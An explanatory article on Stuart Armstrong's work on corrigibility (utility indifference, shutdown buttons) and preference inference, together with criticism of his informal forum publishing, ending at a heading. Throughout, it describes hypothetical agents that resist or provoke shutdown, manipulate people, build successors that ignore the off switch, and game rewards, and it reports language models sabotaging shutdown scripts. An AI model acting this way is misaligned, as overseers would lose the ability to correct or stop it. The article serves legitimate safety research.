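# Stuart Armstrong's influence on corrigibility and value learning, and the criticisms of his approach

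## Who Stuart Armstrong is and how he published his ideas

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician and philosopher who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He proposed or helped propose several ideas that are now in common use among alignment researchers. The four most discussed are a way to make an AI neutral about being switched off, a proof that behaviour alone does not reveal a person's preferences, a design for a question-answering AI that gains nothing by manipulating its readers, and an account of what happens to an AI's goals when the concepts behind them break down. Much of this work first appeared as forum posts, which some readers have found too sketchy to judge.

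### Career

Armstrong became known for his work at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a centre at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, the podcast host Daniel Filan introduced him as a former senior researcher there who had worked on subjects from AI safety to "how to spread between galaxies by disassembling the planet Mercury". On Foresight Institute's *Stuart Armstrong* page, he says his AI work involved defining goals for AI, mapping humanity's "partially defined values" into them, and writing safety requirements general enough for designers to build in. He worked on the safety requirements with people at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He also collaborated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the mathematics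 of safe AI.

In February 2022, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman launched Aligned AI in Oxford. The EA Forum describes it as a benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. The company planned to sell alignment as a service for today's limited systems so that its methods would be in wide use before anyone built a much more capable one. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question session that March, Armstrong repeated the company's view that solving its central research problem was "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment".

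His latest dated research, from early 2025, concerns commercial language models rather than the idealised agents of his earlier papers. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used one language model to screen prompts sent to another for attempts to bypass its safeguards. A forum post from the same period, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, challenged another team's explanation of why a retrained chatbot misbehaved. Aligned AI (2025) was still posting on social media in November of that year, though about OpenAI's finances, and no research by Armstrong dated 2026 is easy to find.

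### The two problems behind the work

Suppose a woman buys a robot to tidy her flat. Its designers give it a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the robot prefers. A tidy flat at six o'clock is worth 10 and an untidy one 0. They also make it an expected utility maximiser, so it picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

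The owner sees the robot carrying a box of old letters to the bin and reaches for the off switch. If the robot lets her press it, the flat stays untidy and the utility is 0. If it blocks her hand and then has a 90% chance of finishing the job, the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it blocks her hand. Staying on matters here only because it helps the robot tidy, as it would help with nearly any other goal. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, traces this argument to the researcher Steve Omohundro, who held that goal-seeking systems would preserve themselves, resist changes to their goals and gather resources, whatever their goals were.

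The robot lacks corrigibility, which means tolerating or assisting human correction, including shutdown, without trying to prevent or manipulate it. A robot that kept its arms out of the way but hid the letters under its casing, so that the owner never thought of the switch, would be no more corrigible.

The more closely real systems resemble maximisers, the more worrying this is. Burden notes that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously choose their behaviour to maximise anything, and leaves open whether very capable AI would.

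If the problem is that the designers chose a bad utility function, they can try adding rules, but they may keep needing more. The owner wanted a tidy flat with the letters still in it, so the designers add a rule about letters. Then they need one about photographs, and one about the half-finished jigsaw on the dining table. Such patches can also fail in stranger ways. Burden retells Bostrom's example of a machine built to make one million paperclips and then shut down. Since it can never be quite certain of its count, it has a reason to go on counting and to turn more and more of the planet into counting equipment.

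The alternative is value learning, in which an AI uses evidence to work out what people want, instead of being told in full. A reward function is the score a learning agent is built to maximise over a course of events, such as a point for every minute that the floor is clear. A policy describes what an agent does in every situation. The robot can watch its owner, piece together her policy, and try to infer a reward function that would explain it. But the letters have sat in the hall for three months. She may treasure them, have forgotten them, or have been meaning to throw them out. Her behaviour is the same in all three cases, even though the right thing to do with the box depends on which one is true.

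Armstrong came to think that the two problems overlap. In a comment that LessWrong collects under *All of Stuart_Armstrong's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that corrigibility "can't be implemented in a value agnostic way" and that it needs some subset of human values to make sense. For example, if the robot tells its owner that the letters are mouldy as she reaches for the switch, it could be giving her useful information or tricking her so that she doesn't use the switch. Telling the two apart takes some grasp of what she would mind. He also held a stronger belief, that corrigibility needs so many human values that achieving it almost amounts to solving alignment as a whole, but he said that he held it much less firmly and that fewer people shared it.

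### A short timeline

- **2010:** utility indifference, in an FHI technical report.
- **2017:** the no-free-lunch result on inferring preferences, with Sören Mindermann; the plan for preference synthesis followed in 2019.
- **2017:** counterfactual oracles; a public contest followed in 2019.
- **2020:** model splintering, which led to the work on concept extrapolation at Aligned AI.

### How the ideas travelled

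Armstrong published his ideas in technical reports, workshop papers and conference papers. Utility indifference began as a technical report and reached a larger audience through work with co-authors. In October 2014 MIRI announced "Corrigibility", which Armstrong, of FHI, wrote with three MIRI researchers. A workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI-2015, a large AI conference, had accepted the paper. Armstrong's own workshop paper on indifference, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, came out in 2015. The next year he and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which introduced a related idea to researchers who train learning systems and may never have looked at MIRI's work. The preference-inference theorem appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

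As well as papers, Armstrong published a long series of posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early thinking about AI risk took place, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. There he could share a half-formed idea, report an experiment or, in the oracle contest, offer money for other people's suggestions. Anyone with an account could reply the same day. By August 2022 his ideas had enough of a following that Larsen and Lifland (2022) devoted a section to Armstrong and his company in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*.

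Armstrong published readily on many subjects, in pieces that varied widely in polish, and he also wrote for people outside his field. *Blessed are the wastrels, for their surplus could save the Earth*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, argued that the world's wasted food might one day save it. His OECD profile page carries a 2023 article on manipulation and the EU's AI Act that he wrote with Gorman and two others.

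### The charge of informality

The complaint that Armstrong's output was prolific but too informal is poorly documented. Most signed criticism is about the substance of his ideas. David Manheim, for instance, thought Aligned AI's plan to get one person's values right and generalise from there was "fragile", because combining preferences runs into several impossibility results. Armstrong answered that he had written about those difficulties himself, and that in practice one could put people's utilities on a reasonable common scale, add them up and maximise the sum. That answer is arguably too quick, since it leaves open who picks the scale, but the disagreement is about how to combine preferences and has little to do with where or how he published.

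The clearest complaint about how Armstrong presented his ideas came in 2022, in a comment on *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, the post in which he announced the company. The commenter, who knew his earlier work, had downvoted the post. They wrote that it implied some new development had made alignment look solvable but did not say what it was, which left them with "no idea if I should be excited". Armstrong replied briefly that the problem felt central in a way that others had not, and that his group had already produced some key concepts. This hardly answered the commenter, who had asked what was different this time.

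Another reader of the same post asked how anyone would know that the problem was solved, and Armstrong answered much more fully. He compared the position to NASA's in 1968, when engineers had not yet achieved a moon landing but could point to solved sub-problems, known physics and a plan that had stood up to probing. The equivalents he listed for his own problem included success wherever full testing is possible, theoretical arguments for the extreme cases, and failed attempts to break the method. The reader replied that most of this was what everybody was aiming for anyway, and Armstrong agreed that the list was not very novel. He wrote that alignment called for far more rigour, "but there is an urgency to get it fast, too".

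The 2025 post on the misbehaving chatbot shows a possible drawback of that urgency. Another team had found that training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure computer code made it give sinister answers to unrelated questions. The post proposed a more mundane explanation, that the extra training had damaged the refinements OpenAI had added and the model was reverting towards simply predicting human text. To test this, the experimenters retrained GPT-4o in the same way, asked it about God and about being drunk, and had the unmodified GPT-4o estimate how likely each answer was to be a human's. It rated the retrained model's answers as far more likely to be human.

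One of the original paper's authors called the post "frustrating". The paper had already reported that all the retrained models were less coherent. The important comparison was with its control models, including one that had learned to write secure code and another that had learned to write insecure code for an educational purpose, but the post had not run its test on either. Without the controls, nobody can tell whether insecure code makes a model sound human or whether any retraining of this kind does. Armstrong replied that the suggestion was "certainly worth looking into" and proposed two further tests. The post had acknowledged, in a section on unexplained issues, that the secure-code model lost coherence without turning nasty, which did not fit the hypothesis. A journal referee would probably have asked for the controls before publication, but on the forum the paper's author asked for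 them publicly, after readers had seen the headline claim.

Armstrong has been fairly hard on his own writing. Reviewing a post that was apparently his, he judged the topic very important but the post "not brilliantly written", and closer to an idea for an approach than to a finished piece of theory. He hoped to revise it but had not found the time. When another writer summed up Aligned AI's method as getting the AI to ask people about unclear cases, he apologised, saying, "I seem to have again failed to communicate what we're doing here". He explained that asking people was a minor part of the method, which he had repeatedly tried to play down.

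Armstrong made his case for posting anyway in remarks to other people. In *All of Stuart_Armstrong's Comments + Replies*, on the Alignment Forum, he advised writing a point up and posting it because this "tends to clarify the issue, for yourself as well as for others". He called one researcher's progress report "a great positive" for keeping the community informed, but told most people not to bother reading it until the final results were in. On that view, a post is a working document. But he faulted a post about another research programme for never making clear what would count as success or failure. A reader had asked him a similar question in 2022.

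He was also candid, at least in conversation, about which of his claims he had proved. He told Filan that the mathematical framework for his recent work might be too general to be the right one. He said he strongly believed another claim, but added, "I have not proven this result". He thought experiment, more than theory, would show whether his approach could succeed at all, and said his group had already learned something from a simple image-sorting task that informed the theory. In a comment on Aligned AI's work, he likewise stressed moving quickly between theory, model and test. Readers who meet his ideas second-hand, through later citations, could easily miss these caveats.

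Koen Holtman, a systems architect who does self-funded research on AI safety, has a more technical complaint about one paper. *Motivated Value Selection* has some proofs, Holtman wrote, but it "does not completely work out the math" to the point where somebody could implement the method. The paper went through a workshop, so forum habits don't explain the missing detail. Holtman has a stake in the criticism, because the work he says does supply that detail is his own. He is even-handed, though, calling the mathematics of *Safely Interruptible Agents* somewhat inaccessible and admitting that people neglected his own first paper on the subject partly because it is so dense.

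Holtman also thinks Armstrong gets too little credit. When a draft cited the "Corrigibility" paper without Armstrong's name, he asked its author to put the name back, because "it was actually Armstrong who came up with indifference methods". This single omission doesn't show a pattern, but the usual short form of the citation also leaves out Armstrong's name. Burden's history attributes the paper's analysis of the off switch to "Soares et al.", after its first author, Nate Soares of MIRI. A reader who knows only that form would naturally assume that MIRI invented indifference.

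## Utility indifference: making an AI neutral about being shut down

### The 2010 construction

The tidying robot blocks its owner's hand because it expects a utility of 9 if it stays on and 0 if she switches it off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed adding the difference, here 9, to the robot's utility in every outcome where she switches it off, so that it expects 9 either way. If p is the probability that she uses the switch, the robot's expected utility is 9(1 − p) + 9p = 9 for any p. It therefore gains nothing by blocking her hand or luring her to the switch.

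In Armstrong's own scenario, someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. A very capable AI would first take control of the explosives or the person. But if it didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would most likely skip that step, because a simpler plan has less chance of failing. Armstrong wanted a way to create this indifference that worked on a utility function nobody fully understood. That ruled out making destruction worth exactly as much to the AI as successful defection, which would require designers to know what defection was and how much the AI valued it. If they knew that, they would just set the value of defection to zero.

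Armstrong's general method starts with an event X that may or may not happen. It groups together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group E, E1 is the set of worlds where X happens and E0 is the set where it doesn't, and U(E1) and U(E0) are their probability-weighted average utilities. The new utility function leaves utilities in E0 unchanged and adds U(E0) − U(E1) to the utility of every world in E1. The average in E1 becomes U(E1) + U(E0) − U(E1) = U(E0), the same as in E0. Because every world in E1 gets the same addition, the agent still ranks those worlds against each other as it did before.

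Moving probability from one half to the other no longer changes the agent's expected utility, and Armstrong proved that the agent makes the same decisions before X whatever X's probability. It also follows that the agent values any plan at U(E0), the plan's worth if X didn't happen, so in effect it plans as though X will never happen.

Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, wired so that one result would almost certainly set off the explosives. The probability of that result stays constant, and the AI can't learn the result early. If it could, it might learn that one half of a group of worlds was impossible. Calculating the average utility of that half would then mean dividing zero by zero, and the software might fail in ways nobody had planned for. A person's decision to press a switch, by contrast, depends on what the person has seen, including whatever the AI has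 shown them. Much of the later trouble with indifference comes from this dependence.

Armstrong also warned in the report about AIs that rewrite themselves. He thought an AI with the adjusted utility function would normally pass the adjustment on, since it would have no reason to drop it, but he said this was not guaranteed. The AI might also keep the adjustment and raise the value of defecting in worlds where X never comes up, which the adjustment doesn't affect.

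### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, replaced the quantum event with a button that programmers can press. The aim was a utility function that would lead an agent to:

1. shut down if someone presses the button;
2. not try to prevent the press;
3. not try to cause the press;
4. build helpers and successors only if those obey the button too;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

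Giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If the reward is too low, the agent will use resources to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed, and if it can't reach the button, it may deliberately do something alarming so that people press it. Even a well-chosen reward doesn't stay right for long, because the agent's circumstances change. For example, an agent that wins the lottery suddenly has much more to lose by shutting down.

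The paper therefore recalculates the payoff for each action, using a variation on Armstrong's technique. Let N be the utility function for normal operation and S the one that rewards a clean shutdown. The agent takes an action a, the programmers press or don't press, and the agent acts again. If they don't press, it gets N. If they do, it gets S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

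Here E stands for expected value. The first term adds the utility the agent would expect if left running, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. By the time the agent chooses its second action, f(a) is fixed, so if the button has been pressed, the agent does whatever scores best on S and shuts down. Before that, its expected utility if the button is pressed is E[S | press, a] + f(a), which equals E[N | no press, a], its expected utility if the button isn't pressed. So it judges every first action by E[N | no press, a] alone, which has two bad consequences.

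Suppose N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It could also build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The formula counts only cases where the button is not pressed, and with the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of them. The expected utility is now 1 × 10 = 10, so the agent builds the arm, even though the coin is still just as likely to land tails. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis for acting so as to see a favourable sign without improving the outcome. An agent with no access to its button could do the same by committing itself to do something destructive whenever its plans went badly, so that people would press the button.

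The other consequence is that the agent may build successors that ignore the button. S has dropped out of the quantity that the agent maximises, so before the press it doesn't care how well a shutdown would go. In the paper's example, an agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose that software which halts on command is worth 99 under N, and software that ignores the button is worth 100. If someone presses the button, the safe software scores 0 under S and the unsafe software scores −1,000, because the machines keep running. With the correction, a press is worth 0 + (99 − 0) = 99 with the safe software and −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 with the unsafe software. The agent therefore chooses the unsafe software, and would do so for any gain in N, however small. Soares and colleagues thought this would be harder to fix than managing the news, since it seems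 to come from the balancing itself.

They added that Armstrong's own version, in his workshop paper of the same year, avoids the problem with successors but still leads agents to act as if they had false beliefs, and so to take bad gambles. They made this point in one sentence, without a worked example. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on alignment, finds the flaw about successors in the 2010 report as well, but credits that report with the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility.

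### The causal repair and its problems

The 2015 paper suggested that causal counterfactuals might stop the agent from managing the news. When the agent conditions on the button staying up, it treats this as evidence about the coin, and with the arm in place it would infer that the coin had landed heads. With a causal counterfactual, the agent instead considers what would happen if an outside intervention held the button up. The coin would still land tails half the time, with or without the arm, so the arm is worth nothing to the agent.

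Arbital credits Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor with a proposal along these lines. Taylor also described a way to imitate the intervention with a hidden die. On rare rolls the die jams the button, on equally rare rolls it presses the button, and otherwise it does nothing. The AI receives N only when the die has jammed the button and S only when the die has pressed it. The AI can't tell which case it is in, but physical force on the button has no effect in either rewarded case, so the AI has no reason to press the button or guard it.

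Taylor then raised two objections. One is that the AI will make bad bets. In the cases it cares about, whether the button goes down doesn't depend on whether anyone tried to press it. The AI would therefore pay a good price for a bet that wins only if people try to press the button and it stays up, which almost never happens in reality.

The other objection, which Taylor credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, seems more serious. Part of the AI's score comes from worlds where the button jams. In some of those worlds, people press the button, see that nothing happens and try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The AI would therefore have an incentive to prevent this in advance, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically. Telling people not to fight back if the button fails would be a poor safeguard. Taylor traced both problems to the AI ignoring nearly all the cases that actually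 occur, and was unsure whether any form of indifference could avoid this.

The bad bets, at least, may be unavoidable. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown and a condition on betting. The betting condition applies to choices that don't change the probability of the event.

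### The wristband robot

Armstrong's fullest answer came in a 2017 paper with O'Rourke. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* distinguishes three goals that the methods serve. A designer may want an agent's reward to depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence that event, may want the agent to behave as though some event could never happen, or may want the agent to change smoothly from one reward to another without preparing for the change or resisting it.

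Their example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door it can give a customer an adult's wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID. Half of the customers are old enough to drink, and judging this by appearance is right two times in three. The robot loses 1 point each time it asks for ID. A human checks 1% of customers afterwards, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 point from the robot for it. Later the same robot serves at the bar, where it gains 1 point for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it gives to someone without one.

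The robot does either job well on its own. When it has both, it gives everyone a wristband, including children, because each wristband means a future sale. This earns it an average of 0.99 points per customer, compared with about 0.50 for judging customers honestly by their looks.

Armstrong and O'Rourke correct this in several ways. One makes the bar reward depend on whether the customer *would have had* a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. The robot can't influence the answer, so it stops handing out extra wristbands. But a robot controlled by a real button needs to respond to what actually happens. For that, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a causal counterfactual, in which a drink counts only if the human checked the customer, and scores plus 1 if the ID was valid and minus 1 if it wasn't. The robot doesn't know whom the human will check, so it treats every customer as someone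 who might be checked. A third method cancels all reward whenever the human makes no check, and the robot then behaves as if the human will always check.

For the smooth change from one reward to another, the agent receives a one-off extra reward equal to what it could still have expected under the old reward, minus what it now expects under the new one. Both expectations take into account everything the agent has observed up to that moment, which solves the problem in the coin example. If the arm presses the button after tails, the old goal is already worth 0, so the extra reward brings the agent's expected total to 0. Building the arm therefore yields an expected 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

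So the paper has a good answer to managing the news, but it does much less about successors. Until the change, the agent acts only to maximise its old reward, and won't give up any of it to make the new one easier to achieve. The paper concedes that the compensatory reward "isn't stable", since an agent that deleted it from its own code would lose nothing. It suggests subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which would leave the agent a small stake in what happens after the change. The paper treats strange beliefs as a tool. An agent that acts as if a coin can't land heads will bet against heads at any odds, which a designer may want. The paper doesn't address Taylor's worry about people whose button has failed. Armstrong and O'Rourke hoped that later research would go beyond indifference, to agents that actively help people to correct them.

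### Interruptible learners and later designs

Armstrong's 2016 paper with Laurent Orseau was about interruptibility in systems that learn by trial and error. If people keep stopping a cleaning robot near a staircase and it learns to avoid the staircase as a result, the interruptions have distorted its training. According to Arbital, a standard method called Q-learning already avoids this problem because it values each situation by the best action available there, not by what happened when someone intervened. Another method, Sarsa, learns from what actually happened, so it can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it, but a small change to the algorithm fixes this.

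Some press coverage treated the result as a general off switch for AI, though as far as Arbital knew, neither author had claimed this. These learners are easy to interrupt because they cannot represent the possibility that a person might stop them. An AI that understood its own situation would not have this limitation. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, similarly argues that the approach works only where the model of the world leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals.

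Other researchers tried to use uncertainty to make machines defer to people. In the off-switch game of 2017, an AI wants what a human wants but doesn't know what that is, so it treats a shutdown request as useful information and complies. Ryan Carey showed the same year that this approach is brittle, because the AI may have no reason to obey if the programmers make a mistake in the set of goals it considers possible. Indifference at least doesn't depend on getting people's values right. Koen Holtman used indifference in his own designs, one of which has the agent plan as though commands that change its goal will have no effect. Holtman thinks the problem is less hard than MIRI suggests.

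Later theoretical work has mostly been less encouraging. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the button, even when that means giving up something else they value. Thornley proposes that agents decide as though they can't affect how long they will run. Hudson objects that very unlikely events could then dominate an agent's choices, which is close to Taylor's complaint about the hidden die. Aran Nayebi's 2025 scheme replaces balancing with a ranking in which no amount of success at the task can outweigh deference to people or access to the switch.

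Carey and Tom Everitt set a higher standard in 2023. Their agent has to shut down on request, keep people well enough informed to know when to ask, and make sure that it can stop without doing harm. Indifference gives an agent no reason to do the last two. A commenter on Arbital's article similarly complained that corrigibility was meant to reflect a kind of intellectual humility, whereas indifference is "aimed at resolving some of the symptoms of the underlying issue".

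### The argument in 2025

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025) is a LessWrong repost of part of MIRI's online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes how MIRI looked for an AI that would let people switch it between two utility functions with a button, and why the attempts failed. Designers can scale the two functions so that the AI expects the same utility from each, but this works only until its prospects change. After a setback, the AI would press the button itself to get the payoff from the other function. A cleverer scheme in effect makes the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. That AI would have a reason to terrify its user after every setback, which is another case of managing the news.

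One commenter came up with a solution within minutes, then found that it was very similar to Armstrong's method with a known fix. In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for each minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If someone presses it when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 to make up for the 10 extra minutes, so he has no reason to press it or to stop Alice from pressing it. Getting lost first doesn't help him either, because the payment depends on where he really is.

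The commenter held that this fully solves the narrow problem of switching between goals, and wondered why MIRI's material still presented it as open. The commenter seems to be right about the incentive to press or protect the button, and MIRI's story about the terrified user doesn't apply to this version. But MIRI also wanted an AI that would put the same button on any new robots it built. The commenter pointed out that Bob would not spend even one second on a route that kept him near both landmarks, and he wouldn't spend one on fitting another agent with a button either.

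Other commenters doubted that this mathematics applies to current AI. One argued that expected utility describes humans, states and companies badly, and language models no better. Another replied that it was still the best theory of rational agents available. They also disagreed about experiments by Palisade Research in which language models had sabotaged a shutdown script. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, had investigated and concluded that the models were confused about what their instructions required. When his team told them that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, they stopped resisting. A Palisade employee answered that some models in its own tests had kept resisting despite explicit instructions. Indifference is a remedy only if the models were protecting a goal rather than misreading their instructions, and the experiments leave it unclear which they were doing.

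Researchers have tried Hudson's method, which is based on indifference, on language models. The method lets the agent reject any change to its goal without penalty. It then scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent did reject changes, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent considers only its immediate score. Suppose finishing a job adds 10 to the score and disabling the off switch first subtracts 1. The agent scores 10 plus the bonus if it works with the switch intact and accepts changes, but at most 9 plus the bonus if it disables the switch, so it leaves the switch alone.

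Hudson says that this avoids the incentive that earlier indifference schemes gave an agent to make itself overly optimistic just before a shutdown, and that an extended version also covers successors. The 2026 conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation* reports that agents with such goals accepted shutdown and goal changes in simple navigation puzzles, and that language models given the goals in their prompts did the same while writing code. If an agent can disable the shutdown switch without any loss to itself, the method gives it no strict reason not to, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that disrupting the switch carries a penalty.

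## Inferring what people want: the no-free-lunch result and preference synthesis

An AI that lets people switch it off still needs a goal while it is on. The tidying robot's owner has left her letters in the hall for three months, and the robot has to work out whether she wants to keep them.

The usual technical approach to working out what people want is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. This requires an assumption about how people turn wants into actions. Early methods assumed that people act optimally. Many later ones assume "noisy" rationality, meaning that people tend to choose better actions but slip at random. Real mistakes are often more systematic. If a smoker tries to quit and fails every day, a method that expects random slips will infer that the smoker wants to smoke.

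### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much an AI could learn about a person's preferences if it assumed nothing about how rational people are. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into the person's policy π, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The AI has to infer both p and R from π alone. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already has a complete description of π, including what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help.

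Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes one line: let p be a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Suppose the owner of some letters can only keep them or bin them, and she keeps them. At least three explanations fit her choice.

| Explanation | Reward for keeping | Reward for binning | How she chooses |
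|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Keeps the letters whatever the rewards |

The robot should guard the letters if she is rational and throw them away if she is anti-rational. If she is indifferent, it doesn't matter what happens to them. Everything else she does can be interpreted in the same way. We can call her perfectly rational by giving her a point for whatever action she takes in each situation, or perfectly anti-rational by deducting one instead.

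An AI that acts on a guess could therefore do badly. Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a reward function and the score a policy gets. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

This isn't very surprising, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph. Scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones, a habit known as Occam's razor. The paper's more original claim is that Occam's razor fails for preferences. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

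If a planner and reward function fit π, running the planner on the reward function produces π, so the pair can't be much simpler than π itself. But a programmer who has π can turn it into any of the explanations in the table with a few more lines of code, so these "degenerate" pairs are about as simple as a pair can be.

Negating both parts of the pair creates a similar problem. If (p, R) fits the policy, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as the true pair even though it reverses everything the person wants. These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could otherwise invent one in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair.

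Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A true account of those people would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. People in different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and individuals contradict their own earlier answers.

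A critic on the Alignment Forum disputed this part of the argument, saying that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by running her real planner on her real reward function. If so, a search for short programs would find this true pair before the degenerate ones, because each degenerate pair contains her policy and the true pair would be the shortest way to write that policy.

Armstrong agreed that this step had much weaker formal support than the first theorem. He compared the true pair to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures, one showing what the person does and the other showing which of her actions are mistakes. A degenerate pair unpacks into the first picture and a nearly blank one, so its file should be smaller. He also pointed out that simplicity still wouldn't separate the true pair from its opposite. The critic replied that almost any scientific theory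 has a slightly longer, twisted version, and nobody abandons Occam's razor because of it. If the true pair were the shortest, a strict enough search would find it, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument depends heavily on the step they didn't prove.

### Reception

In their published reviews, the NeurIPS referees disagreed about *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). One called its quality, originality and significance excellent. Another complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on humans, and doubted that it would have much impact when it offered so few solutions. A third thought that the no-free-lunch theorem added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, but called the result about simplicity "novel and important". The third referee also wanted better support for the assumption that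 the true pair is complex, and raised the paper's score after reading the authors' defence of it. The current version of the paper labels this assumption a conjecture.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made the problem a central part of a series of posts on value learning. *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) defines the aim as learning from human behaviour a utility function that would let an AI do better for people than they could for themselves. Shah thought this was probably the wrong aim. He also thought it was difficult, because to do better than people, an AI has to know when they are making mistakes.

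A commenter suggested that the AI could learn how people would like to live while they worked out their values, and then learn their values from those lives. Shah replied that this too relied on an assumption about mistakes, namely that people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. The commenter admitted that they were almost certainly wrong about that as well.

In the comments on Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020), a reader suggested that it might be safer to treat everything people do as what they want. Shah agreed that the result would be an AI that imitates humans. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because imitation requires only the policy. But researchers disagree about whether imitating humans is safe, and competition would probably push developers to build something more capable. Shah's review also noted that nobody had proved that simplicity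 doesn't work, and that human assumptions help.

### How much an AI has to be told

Armstrong and Mindermann left open the possibility of inferring preferences. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. They can't do this from behaviour alone, so they must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. An AI would need some of these too. Armstrong felt that a few would probably be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists believed.

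Designers often add such assumptions without noticing. In an online talk, Armstrong gave the example of a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article that the programmer thinks is fine. The programmer "fixes the bug", but the filter's result was wrong only by the programmer's own values. Correcting the filter this way works fairly well because people's values tend to be similar.

Researchers who model biased agents state their assumptions more openly. Owain Evans and colleagues had already designed methods that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. A later conference submission described a method that learns the planner itself, starting from noisy rationality and adjusting it to fit behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann called this "a promising first try". These methods can go wrong if people don't plan in the way the designers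 expect. Shah's review mentions a case in which a simpler model of people was more robust than a more realistic one.

The problem also matters for newer work on assistance games, in which an AI helps a user whose goal it can't see. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) aimed to make these games work in more complex settings, using a learned model of human actions. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, the assistant needs an assumption about how the user's actions relate to the goal, as well as a way to predict those actions.

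In his talk, Armstrong hoped to "unlock" the large psychology literature, which already describes many human biases. He said an AI couldn't use it at the time because it was "basically just text". Designers would first have to supply enough assumptions for an AI to make sense of that text. He guessed that this first 2% of the work would be hard and the other 98% easy.

Language models may have made that first step much easier. They learn from text in which people constantly describe what they want and what they regret, and their answers can reflect most people's judgement that paying more because of an irrelevant number is a bias, while paying more for better chocolate is not. This is consistent with the theorem, because the judgements come from the writers and not from behaviour alone. But the text doesn't settle whose judgement the AI should adopt when people disagree.

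Armstrong accepted part of this argument when a reader pointed out that AI had learned to recognise cats without anyone specifying how. He was willing to believe that similar methods could learn how people understand each other's minds, given the right data. But he thought this wouldn't settle what people want in situations where their preferences are undefined.

### The 2019 agenda

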